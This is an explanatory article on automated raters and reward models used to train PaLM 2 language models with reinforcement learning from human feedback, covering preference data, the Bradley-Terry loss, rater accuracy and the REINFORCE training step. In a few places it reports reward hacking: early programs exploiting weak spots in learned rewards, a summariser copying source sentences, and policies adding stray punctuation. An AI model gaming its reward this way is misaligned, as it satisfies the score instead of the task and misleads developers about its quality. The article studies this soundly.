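# AutoRaters: automated raters as reward models for online reinforcement learning of language models

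## What an AutoRater is and where the idea came from

An AutoRater, or automated rater, is a model that scores or compares a language model's answers in place of a person. It can evaluate a finished language model or supply the reward for training one with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. Google researchers studied this use of AutoRaters in 2023 and 2024 with PaLM 2, the company's family of language models at the time. They usually trained the rater once, on choices people had already made between pairs of answers, and then used it to score everything the language model wrote.

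### Why people cannot supply the scores

Reinforcement learning needs many scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 make two million attempts in a training run, and every attempt needed a score. For summarisation, their most demanding task, they collected 60,000 human judgements, about one for every 33 attempts.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. The average comparison took three to five seconds. At that speed, two million judgements for one training run would take about 1,700 to 2,800 hours of unbroken work, and reading a forum post with two summaries takes much longer than watching two clips. Christiano and colleagues called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively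 expensive" and set out to reduce the amount needed by several orders of magnitude. They had people judge a small sample, trained a model to predict those judgements, and used the model to score the rest.

An example from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI study by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, shows how the parts work. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that tomorrow he has his first ever date, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming, and he doesn't know what to bring or what to do there. In one candidate summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and what they should do. In another, it is his first ever date, they are cycling to the beach, he would like some tips, and he is a bit nervous and excited.

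Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. By that standard, the version with the girl from the festival omits the main point of the post, which is that this is a first date. The other omits how he and the girl met and uses some of its few words on his nerves. A human rater, a person paid to compare or score answers, reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. The post, the two summaries and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

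Researchers ask people to choose between answers rather than score each one out of ten, because people score inconsistently. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that raters struggled to make fine distinctions on an absolute scale, and that a model learned almost as much from comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the same reason for using comparisons.

The festival summary came from a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The team made it by training a general language model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Imitation limits how good the summaries can get, because the training pushes the model to reproduce careless examples along with good ones and penalizes an invented fact no more than an odd choice of synonym. The summary with the nerves came from a policy, the term for a language model being trained with reinforcement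 learning. The policy starts out as a copy of the SFT model.

The reward model drives the change. Stiennon and colleagues also made theirs from the supervised summariser, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on preference pairs until the summary that people had chosen tended to get the higher number. Once trained, the reward model can score a summary without a second one for comparison. This is necessary because during training the policy writes one summary of each new post, and that summary must be scored immediately, though no person may ever have looked at the post. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

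### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers call such training "online" in two different senses. Some mean that the policy writes new answers during training, gets a score for each immediately, and changes in response. Others mean that human raters keep judging the policy's latest answers, and the developers retrain the reward model on the new labels. A project can easily be online in only the first sense, with a policy that writes new answers every minute and human labels that nobody has updated for a year.

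The usual PaLM 2 setup worked this way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes RLHF as an online method, although the reward model learns from a fixed set of human preferences. "Online" here refers only to the policy's answers, which it writes during training. In the study's experiment on a helpful assistant, the policy was a very small PaLM 2 model, while the human raters had compared answers from a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size). The raters therefore never saw answers from the policy that their judgements were used to train.

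Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also from Google, likewise drew their human labels from collections that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. They point out that a fixed reward model goes "stale" as the policy changes, because the policy's answers look less and less like those the reward model was trained on. Developers can periodically train a new reward model on the latest policy's answers, but Lee and colleagues describe this as time-consuming.

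Ziegler and colleagues, who use "online" to describe the labelling, compared training with and without fresh labels. In their online runs, human raters judged new answers throughout, and the team retrained the reward model nineteen times after the initial round. In their offline runs, the reward model learned only from answers by the original language model. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71 per cent of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Fresh labels made almost no difference on two style tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. Raters split evenly on one and 52 to 48 on the other. The team suspected that style needs so few labels that the first batch is enough.

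The 71 per cent figure calls for some caution because raters from a single firm, Scale AI, both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous", since a policy may have learned those raters' habits. Still, the reports of inaccurate summaries support the same conclusion.

A year later Stiennon and colleagues said they had moved to the "offline setting", which changed the meaning of the word again. They still sent out comparisons in batches, some with summaries from the current policy, and retrained on all the comparisons collected so far, but they no longer did this in the middle of a training run. The PaLM 2 experiments went further and used labels that other people had already collected for other models. The least ambiguous name for the PaLM 2 method is online reinforcement learning on offline preference data.

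### What people call an AutoRater

The word "AutoRater" is also ambiguous. It means a model that replaces a human rater, regardless of how the model was built or how its scores are used. In practice, people apply it to a reward model used to train a policy, to a prompted rater (a general language model given written instructions to score or compare answers), and to any model used only to evaluate policies after training. These categories overlap because a prompted rater can be used for either training or evaluation.

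In *West-of-N*, a largely Google study of how to generate extra preference pairs, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) use "reward model" and "Autorater" for different models. The reward model trains the policy. The Autorater is a smaller model, trained on human preferences held back for testing, which they use only to check the policy independently of the reward model. They also prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 as a second judge.

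Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, use the term more broadly. Their own autorater, FLAMe, is a PaLM 2 model trained on 5.3 million human judgements from 102 tasks, but they also apply the term to GPT-4 and similar models that are only prompted to judge. They distinguish autoraters from reward models in two ways. Reward models learn mainly from preference pairs, whereas FLAMe also learns from ratings, yes-or-no questions and written explanations. Reward models also give an overall verdict, whereas a user can ask FLAMe about one aspect of an answer, such as its safety. The two categories overlap, though, since Vu and colleagues also tune a version of FLAMe on preference pairs and evaluate it on RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

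Elsewhere, "autorater" usually means a model that is prompted to judge outputs but isn't used in training. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) uses Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo as "auto-raters" to compare answers to questions about *Les Misérables*. The auto-rater in *HelpBench* (2026) grades privacy and security advice against a list of criteria.

The PaLM 2 papers mostly call the source of the training reward a "reward model". Lee and colleagues use that term, and call the prompted model that produces preference labels in place of people an "AI labeler". Eisenstein and colleagues also say "reward model", and reserve "autoeval" for a larger one that grades the finished policies. No known Google document from 2022 to 2024 calls the training reward an AutoRater, though one may exist. The usage had appeared by 2026, when *ODRPO* (2026) discussed "auto-rater rewards" for reinforcement learning.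 The difference is one of vocabulary, since a PaLM 2 reward model stands in for a human rater under either name. But readers can learn little from a good result "according to the autorater" until they know whether the same model also supplied the reward.

### From video clips to PaLM 2

Before researchers began learning rewards from human feedback, they usually wrote a formula for the reward when training a language model with reinforcement learning. For summaries, the standard formula was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a summary written by a person. ROUGE is instant and takes little compute, but it is a poor measure of quality because a good summary in different words scores badly.

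Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made learning a reward from human comparisons work with large neural networks. They credit a line of earlier work going back to 2011. Their programs played Atari games and moved simulated robots, while people watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred. Most of the standard tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With about an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a usable formula for the reward. People kept labelling clips during training, and the team found that this stopped the program from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. Such exploitation was an early example of what people now call reward hacking.

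Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained a model to continue text in a desired style, and human raters preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarisation went less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters liked the results better than summaries written by people, but no better than the first three sentences of the text. The researchers thought some raters were treating copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut along with the raters' taste, and the policy had learned to copy in response.

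Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by managing their raters much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and by using larger models. Human raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a purely supervised model ten times the size only 43 per cent of the time. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the users' about 65 per cent of the time. The team also released its nearly 65,000 comparisons, which were used in the Google studies by Lee and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Pace and colleagues.

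Google described its first PaLM model in 2022 and PaLM 2 in 2023. PaLM 2 came in several sizes, which *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) matches to their product names on Google's cloud service: XXS (Gecko), XS (Otter), S (Bison) and L (Unicorn). Lee and colleagues trained XS policies with XS reward models and mostly used L to produce AI labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used L to judge an XXS policy. Results from these papers therefore concern policies much weaker than the best models Google had.

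The move to Gemini, the next model family, was gradual. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments on both PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, and Vu and colleagues were still building on PaLM 2 in the year that Gemini 1.5 Pro was itself used as a rater.

In 2026 developers score answers with reward models, prompted graders and programmatic checks, such as looking an answer up in a stored key. *ODRPO* describes AI feedback as widely used where no such check is possible. Developers can also combine these methods. *AutoRule* (2025), for example, adds a prompted grader's verdicts on a list of rules to an ordinary reward model's score. Programmatic checks can also reward wrong answers. In an experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where a language model had written the key, about 18 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong.

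## Training the rater on recorded human preferences

### Two public collections of choices

Most of the PaLM 2 experiments used human preferences from two public datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of conversations with an AI assistant.

Stiennon and colleagues started from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow. They also required the writer's summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that length would have little effect on quality. That left 123,169 posts. The summaries to be compared came from the Reddit users themselves, the supervised model, policies at different stages of training and some simpler baselines, so the two summaries in a pair often had different kinds of source. Freelancers hired through Upwork and workers at two labelling firms,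 Scale and Lionbridge, judged the pairs.

Lee and colleagues count 92,000 comparisons in this collection, while Stiennon and colleagues reported nearly 65,000. The most likely explanation is that the public files contain more comparisons than Stiennon and colleagues counted.

Anthropic's collection consists of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with two possible next replies written by an Anthropic language model. A human annotator chose the more informative and honest reply in the "helpful" part of the collection, and the safer one in the "harmless" part. Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model on a subset of each part. Each subset had over 40,000 training pairs and about 2,000 test pairs.

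Labels like these are quite noisy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B, trained as a reward model on the Anthropic data, scored no more than 60 per cent on the part of RewardBench that tests telling good answers from great ones, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings from NVIDIA, scored more than 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels, but they work at NVIDIA, and the two collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so label noise may not account for all of it.

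### From a choice to a number

To get from people's choices to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the human rater chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. When the two answers have equal scores, that probability is one half.

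Training means adjusting the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made. The loss for one preference pair, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Take the beach post again. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the summary that mentions the first date and 0.4 to the one that mentions the festival. The gap is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first-date summary at 0.69. If the human rater did prefer it, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose the festival summary, the loss is 1.17. The same arithmetic for other gaps shows how expensive a confident mistake is:

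| Gap between the scores | Probability for the higher-scored answer | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

More surprising labels push harder on the gap. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so with a gap of 0.8, a confirming label pushes with strength 0.31 and a contradicting label with strength 0.69.

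The two pushes balance when the model's probability matches the real split of opinion. If 69 people in 100 preferred the first-date summary, the average loss would reach its minimum, about 0.62, at a score gap of 0.8. In principle, then, the gap reflects how divided people are as well as which summary most of them preferred. But a pair often has only one label, so the model has to estimate the split from similar pairs.

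The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both summaries of the beach post gives 101.2 and 100.4 but leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. The amount added could differ from post to post without changing any prediction. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a higher score on one prompt than on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise finds no probabilistic meaning in the absolute score.

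Developers can set a zero point for the scores after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero, which fixes one constant for the whole collection but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe a finer correction that subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result is the log odds that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Developers who combine several reward models also have to account for the constants, since they may differ between models.

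### How accurate the PaLM 2 reward models were

Lee and colleagues started their reward models from PaLM 2 XS and trained them on the labelled pairs for two or three epochs, until loss and accuracy stopped improving. For summaries they also tried starting from the SFT model, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, but this gave slightly lower accuracy (78.7 per cent, against 79.3 per cent with PaLM 2 XS).

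A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs, kept out of training, in which it gives the higher score to the answer the human rater chose. The models trained on human labels had an accuracy of 79.3 per cent on summaries, 76.0 per cent on helpful dialogue and 72.1 per cent on harmless dialogue.

These figures are less modest when compared with how often people agree with each other. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that their hired raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2 points), and that the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4 points). The reward model's 79.3 per cent is higher than either, but that doesn't make it a better judge than a person.

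Suppose that on every pair, 85 people in 100 prefer the same answer. Two people picked at random then agree about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A rater that always sides with the majority matches a randomly chosen person's label more often, 85 per cent of the time. No rater can do better, since 15 labels in every 100 go against the majority.

The limit on accuracy is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. Suppose people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people again agree 75 per cent of the time, but the best possible accuracy is now also 75 per cent, because any rater can only guess on the split pairs. Agreement of 73 to 77 per cent is therefore compatible with a limit anywhere from 73 to about 87 per cent. The summary reward model could be close to its limit or several points below it, and the comparison is rougher still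 because the agreement figures come from a different sample of pairs. The 72.1 per cent on harmlessness is harder to interpret, as it could reflect either a weaker model or more disagreement about what is safe. These figures also don't show whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy.

### Ratings instead of choices

A preference pair doesn't record how good either answer was. People can instead rate single answers, and the reward model can be trained to predict the rating. The loss is then the squared error, so if people gave an answer a 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. This also removes the free constant, because the model has to match the rating itself.

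Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and choices for the same answers, which a fair comparison of the two methods requires. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which of the two answers was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each method. On RewardBench, the model that predicted helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5.

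Most of that gap closed once the pairwise loss accounted for preference strength. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" label counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, and the score rose to 92.7. An older method, which subtracts the preference strength from the score difference inside the sigmoid and so requires a larger difference for stronger preferences, stayed at 91.5. The best results came from a model trained first on ratings and then on weighted pairs, which reached 93.7, and 94.1 after a further adjustment.

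Helpfulness ratings and preference labels carry somewhat different information. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Wang and colleagues also cleaned their labels. For each pair they kept the three most similar judgements, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged out to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though some of that rise follows automatically from removing judgements that disagree. Such cleaning doesn't always help. Pace and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues got worse reward models when they filtered out low-confidence labels, and suspect that the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality.

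### One rater for many tasks

For FLAMe, Vu and colleagues instead gathered as many kinds of human judgement as they could. They converted each dataset into text tasks containing instructions, the material to judge and the verdict to produce. This took three to four hours per dataset and sometimes required contacting the people who had made it. In one example, the material is a news article about a London council selling a Henry Moore sculpture, and a summary that says the sculpture is on a concrete plinth. The task is to decide whether the article supports everything in the summary. The correct output is "No", with the explanation that the article never mentions a plinth.

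FLAMe therefore needs no special output layer or Bradley-Terry loss. The 24-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model learns to write the verdict one token at a time, like any other text. This training raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 62.9 to 86.0 per cent. Fifty more training steps on four sets of preference pairs raised it to 87.8 per cent, above the two versions of GPT-4 that Vu and colleagues tested (85.9 and 84.7).

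The FLAMe models beat the prompted commercial models on eight of twelve tests of raters. They did worse on others, including a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (91.4 against 94.6 for GPT-4) and one on literary translation. A third version, trained on a reweighted mixture of tasks, scored 87.0 on RewardBench with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples. That result is less impressive because Vu and colleagues, as they acknowledge, used RewardBench scores to choose the weights. They didn't train a policy with FLAMe in these tests, but they used it to choose among candidate Python programs, which raised the rate of correct first submissions by 6 to 10 per cent.

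### Extra pairs from the best and worst answers

Doubling the human-labeled data raises accuracy by only about one percentage point, according to a figure that Pace and colleagues cite from Stiennon and colleagues. West-of-N adds synthetic preference pairs, which no person has judged. A first rater, trained on human preferences, selects the best and worst of 64 answers that the SFT model has written to one prompt, and these form a new pair with the best marked as the winner. Pace and colleagues then train a new reward model on equal parts human and synthetic pairs, using the same loss.

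This works because the two answers are extremes. A rater with 70 per cent accuracy makes many mistakes on two random answers, which are often close in quality, but it is much less likely to confuse the best of 64 with the worst. Pace and colleagues prove a version of this: if the first rater's probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, or 90 per cent when ε is 0.05. The proof assumes that people would be almost unanimous on some pair of answers, which may not hold for every prompt.

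Pace and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with T5-XXL, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters. A reward model trained on half of the human data was 70.9 per cent accurate, and adding West-of-N pairs raised this to 72.5. Labelling just two random answers per prompt instead lowered accuracy to 70.2, and pairing the best answer with a random one lowered it to 69.5.

They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, then used their separate Autorater to compare that choice with an ordinary SFT answer. The chosen answer won 85.2 per cent of the time with the original reward model and 90.4 per cent with the West-of-N one. The improvement may be partly because the extra pairs come from the SFT model itself, so the reward model is trained on the kind of answer it will have to score. The gains were smaller where the first rater was weaker, as expected, because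 the method uses that rater's judgements as training data.

### Predicting how people split

Many raters learn from a single verdict per pair of answers, often the majority's, so a 51 to 49 split looks the same in the data as a unanimous choice. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a rater to predict the share of people who would prefer the second answer. When a pair has several labels, the target is the observed share. When it has only one, they train the rater by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted share and y is 1 if the person preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise.

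Under this reward, the rater does best on average by outputting the true share of people who prefer the second answer. If that share is 70 in 100, a rater that outputs 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that outputs 1 gets 0.70.

Li and colleagues compared both methods using Google's Gemma-2-9B and 50,000 labels for each. One label on each of 50,000 prompts gave a lower mean squared error (0.076) than ten labels on each of 5,000 (0.097). The rater trained with one label per prompt also gave the same verdict 89 per cent of the time when the two answers were swapped, compared with 81 per cent for the best untrained method. However, rescaling the untrained model's confidence gave slightly better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

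Li and colleagues generated the labels in this experiment by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a variety of imagined people. The rater therefore learned the distribution of a model's simulated opinions, which may differ from that of real opinions. On a separate test with three human experts per item, the rater agreed with the majority 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4. This is good evidence about majority verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the rater can predict how divided people are.

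*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that represents uncertainty about a single answer's score by assigning a probability to each possible score. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case under particular assumptions about those probabilities.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model that produces no intermediate reasoning tends to learn surface patterns. If most of the preferred answers in the training data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant.

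One remedy is to have the rater write out its reasoning before judging. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer names two and the other names three. A prompted rater chose the longer list because it was more detailed, while their trained rater took into account that the user had asked for two.

Mahan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write reasoning and a verdict for each pair of responses, and checked the verdict against the recorded label. They trained the model to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one. On new pairs from the same collection, the resulting rater was no more accurate than a Bradley-Terry model; both scored about 73 to 74 per cent. On RewardBench, which covers less familiar material, it scored 81.9 per cent, against 78.9 per cent for a version that gave its verdict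 without reasoning.

The difference was much larger when the training data covered mathematics, code and logic. The Bradley-Terry model got about 94 per cent right on new pairs from that collection, but did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The reasoning rater got 90.2 per cent right on the new pairs and 87.2 per cent on the RewardBench questions.

A rater's accuracy depends heavily on how it learns to reason. When Mahan and colleagues kept only the successful reasoning and trained the model to imitate it, its accuracy on the original collection was almost the same as the untrained model's. Training on explanations written by people didn't help either. Wang and colleagues trained one rater to reproduce annotators' written justifications along with their verdicts, and another only to name the better answer. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0, and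 both scored lower than the same team's models that output a number.

Reasoning also increases the compute needed for each score. Mahan and colleagues obtained their reported accuracies by taking a majority vote over 32 separate pieces of reasoning, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model needs one pass through the network, whereas a reasoning rater, as *CAMEL* (2026) points out, uses more compute with every token it writes. *CAMEL* makes further reflection depend on the rater's confidence, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines an ordinary reward model with a reasoning one to save compute. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes the reasoning, and a second reads it together with the answers and gives each answer a score. The two models are trained together, and when there are only two answers to compare,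 the Bradley-Terry formula again links scores to preferences.

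## Using the rater's score in online reinforcement learning

### One training step

Once developers have trained the reward model, they freeze it and use its scores to train the policy. In the PaLM 2 experiments of Lee and colleagues, a training step for summaries went like this:

1. The training program draws a Reddit post, such as the one about the first date at the beach.
2. The policy writes one summary of it. It picks each token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, so the same post can produce a different summary next time.
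3. The frozen reward model reads the post and the finished summary and outputs a score, say 1.2.
4. Another network, the value model, supplies a baseline: its estimate of the score this policy usually gets on this post. If the estimate is 0.7, the summary did 0.5 better than expected. This difference is the advantage.
5. The program adjusts the policy so that it becomes slightly more likely to write the same tokens again. With a score of 0.4, the advantage would have been −0.3, and the tokens would have become less likely.
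6. The program draws new posts, and the updated policy summarises those.

Lee and colleagues processed 128 answers in each step. For the dialogue tasks, the prompts were conversations from Anthropic's collection.

The algorithm is a version of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its loss for one answer is

loss = − Σ_t log π(a_t | x_t) · ( R − V(x_t) )

Here x_t is the prompt plus the tokens the policy has generated so far, a_t is the next token it generated, and π(a_t | x_t) is the policy's probability for that token. R is the reward model's score, and V(x_t) is the value model's estimate of R given x_t. The value model is trained at the same time to minimise the squared error (R − V(x_t))² over all tokens.

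The same R appears in every term of the sum, although the reward model scores each answer only once. Formally, each token gets its own reward, but Lee and colleagues set all of these to zero except the last, so the total reward from any token onwards is the final score. A reward model learns from finished answers, so its score for half a sentence would mean little. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) also reward only the final token because their rater is meant for complete, grammatical summaries.

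The training signal is crude because the score applies to the whole summary. If a summary has twenty good words and one invented detail, the low score counts against the good words too. The policy needs many summaries to learn which words lowered the score. It can learn this because invented details appear in low-scoring summaries more often than harmless words do.

### What the baseline does

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

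Suppose the policy can produce only two summaries of the beach post and produces each half the time. The reward model happens to add 100 to every score on this post, so the summaries score 101.2 and 100.4. Without a baseline, each update makes the sampled summary much more likely. Measured on the log odds between the two, sampling the better summary moves the policy 50.6 units towards it, and sampling the worse one moves the policy 50.2 units towards the worse one. The average step is 0.2 units towards the better summary, but any single step is almost entirely noise.

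With a baseline of 100.8, the policy moves 0.2 towards the better summary whichever summary it writes, because writing the worse one gives a negative advantage. The average step is still 0.2, but no step now moves the policy towards the worse summary.

The baseline is only useful if the value model's estimates are reasonable, which they aren't at first. Both Lee and colleagues and Roit and colleagues started the value model from the SFT model, which can write summaries but wasn't trained to predict scores. Roit and colleagues found that poor early estimates could damage an already competent policy, so they trained only the value model for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

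They also used the value model to work out which tokens deserved credit. If its estimate drops sharply after a token, that token probably made the response worse. Their method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the changes in the estimate from each token onwards, giving less weight to changes further ahead. With their setting of 0.95, a change twenty tokens later counts for about 36 per cent as much as an immediate one. A setting of 1 would give the plain difference between score and baseline.

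### How PPO differs

Many other RLHF projects have used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In its basic form, REINFORCE uses a batch of answers for one update and then needs new ones, because the update has changed the policy that wrote them. PPO can make several updates from the same batch. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes this as PPO's main advantage.

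To use slightly outdated answers safely, PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it. If ρ_t is the first divided by the second and A_t is the advantage, training maximises the sum over tokens of

min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function holds the ratio between the two limits. For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. Raising that probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further until the next batch. This makes it less likely that a few lucky answers will change the policy too much.

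Lee and colleagues preferred REINFORCE with a baseline because it was simpler and still effective for their problem. The reward model has the same role in both methods.

### Keeping the policy close to the SFT model

If the score were all that counted, the policy might drift towards text that the reward model happens to rate highly but nobody would want to read. Lee and colleagues therefore trained for a combination of two things:

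J = E[ (1 − β) · r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_RL ‖ π_SFT )

E stands for the average over the answers the policy writes, r is the reward model's score, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. To estimate it, the program divides the probability of each answer the policy has written by that answer's probability under the SFT model, then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios to get a value in nats. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the divergence is zero. At 4 nats, a typical answer is about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, and at 12 nats about 160,000 times.

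Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose one policy has an average reward of 2.0 at 4 nats, and another has 2.3 at 12 nats:

- First policy: 0.95 × 2.0 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.70
- Second policy: 0.95 × 2.3 − 0.05 × 12 = 1.59 (rounded)

The first policy scores higher on the objective, although the second gets a higher score from the reward model. An extra nat improves the objective only if it adds more than about 0.053 points of reward, so the second policy, at 12 nats, would need an average reward of about 2.42 to match the first.

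The penalty also helps keep the reward model's scores meaningful, though it cannot correct a wrong score. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a policy that stays near the SFT model keeps giving answers similar to those the reward model learned from.

A value of 0.05 is also quite permissive. The policy that maximises J exactly has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( (1 − β) · r(x, y) / β )

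With β at 0.05, the exponent is 19 times the score. If two summaries start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.8, the higher-scoring one ends up about four million times as likely as the other. Developers who want a more modest change have to stop training before the policy gets that far, or choose a larger β. The right β also depends on the reward model, since doubling all its scores makes the same penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

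### The PaLM 2 recipe

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS for the policy, the reward model and the value model. They sampled the policy's answers at a temperature of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, a model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. A fairly high temperature produces more varied answers, some of which may score well.

Training ran for 8 epochs. If one epoch is one pass through the roughly 117,000 posts in the training set, the reward model scored about 940,000 summaries in a run, or about ten for every human comparison collected.

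Such a run needs four networks. It trains the policy and the value model, and keeps frozen copies of the reward model and the SFT model, using the SFT model to calculate the KL divergence. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used the same algorithm but trained only small added matrices, which amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of the parameters for text tasks. This reduced peak memory by at most about a quarter, and the policies did about as well as those with all their parameters trained.

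Lee and colleagues chose the final policy in two steps. They first picked four checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different points in training) that had high reward model scores on prompts held back for validation. They then prompted a general language model to compare each checkpoint's answers with the SFT model's, read roughly a dozen examples themselves, and kept the checkpoint with the best combination of win rate and apparent quality. The published results therefore describe a policy selected using a second AutoRater and a brief human check as well as the reward model. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward alone might give a worse policy.

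The trained policies often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of their summaries, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking. They used a script to remove these before showing the summaries to people.

### What people thought of the results

For summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators ranked answers to the same prompt from different policies, with no ties allowed. Three people judged each set. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the SFT model 73 per cent of the time on summaries and 64 per cent on helpful dialogue. They also preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 80 per cent of the time. (A policy trained on labels from an AI model did about as well against the SFT model.)

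Some of this was due to length. The trained policy's summaries averaged 161 characters and the SFT model's 132, and people may favour a longer summary because it has room for more. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted which summary people would prefer from the ratio of the two lengths. They used it to estimate that both win rates would be 61 per cent if the summaries were equally long.

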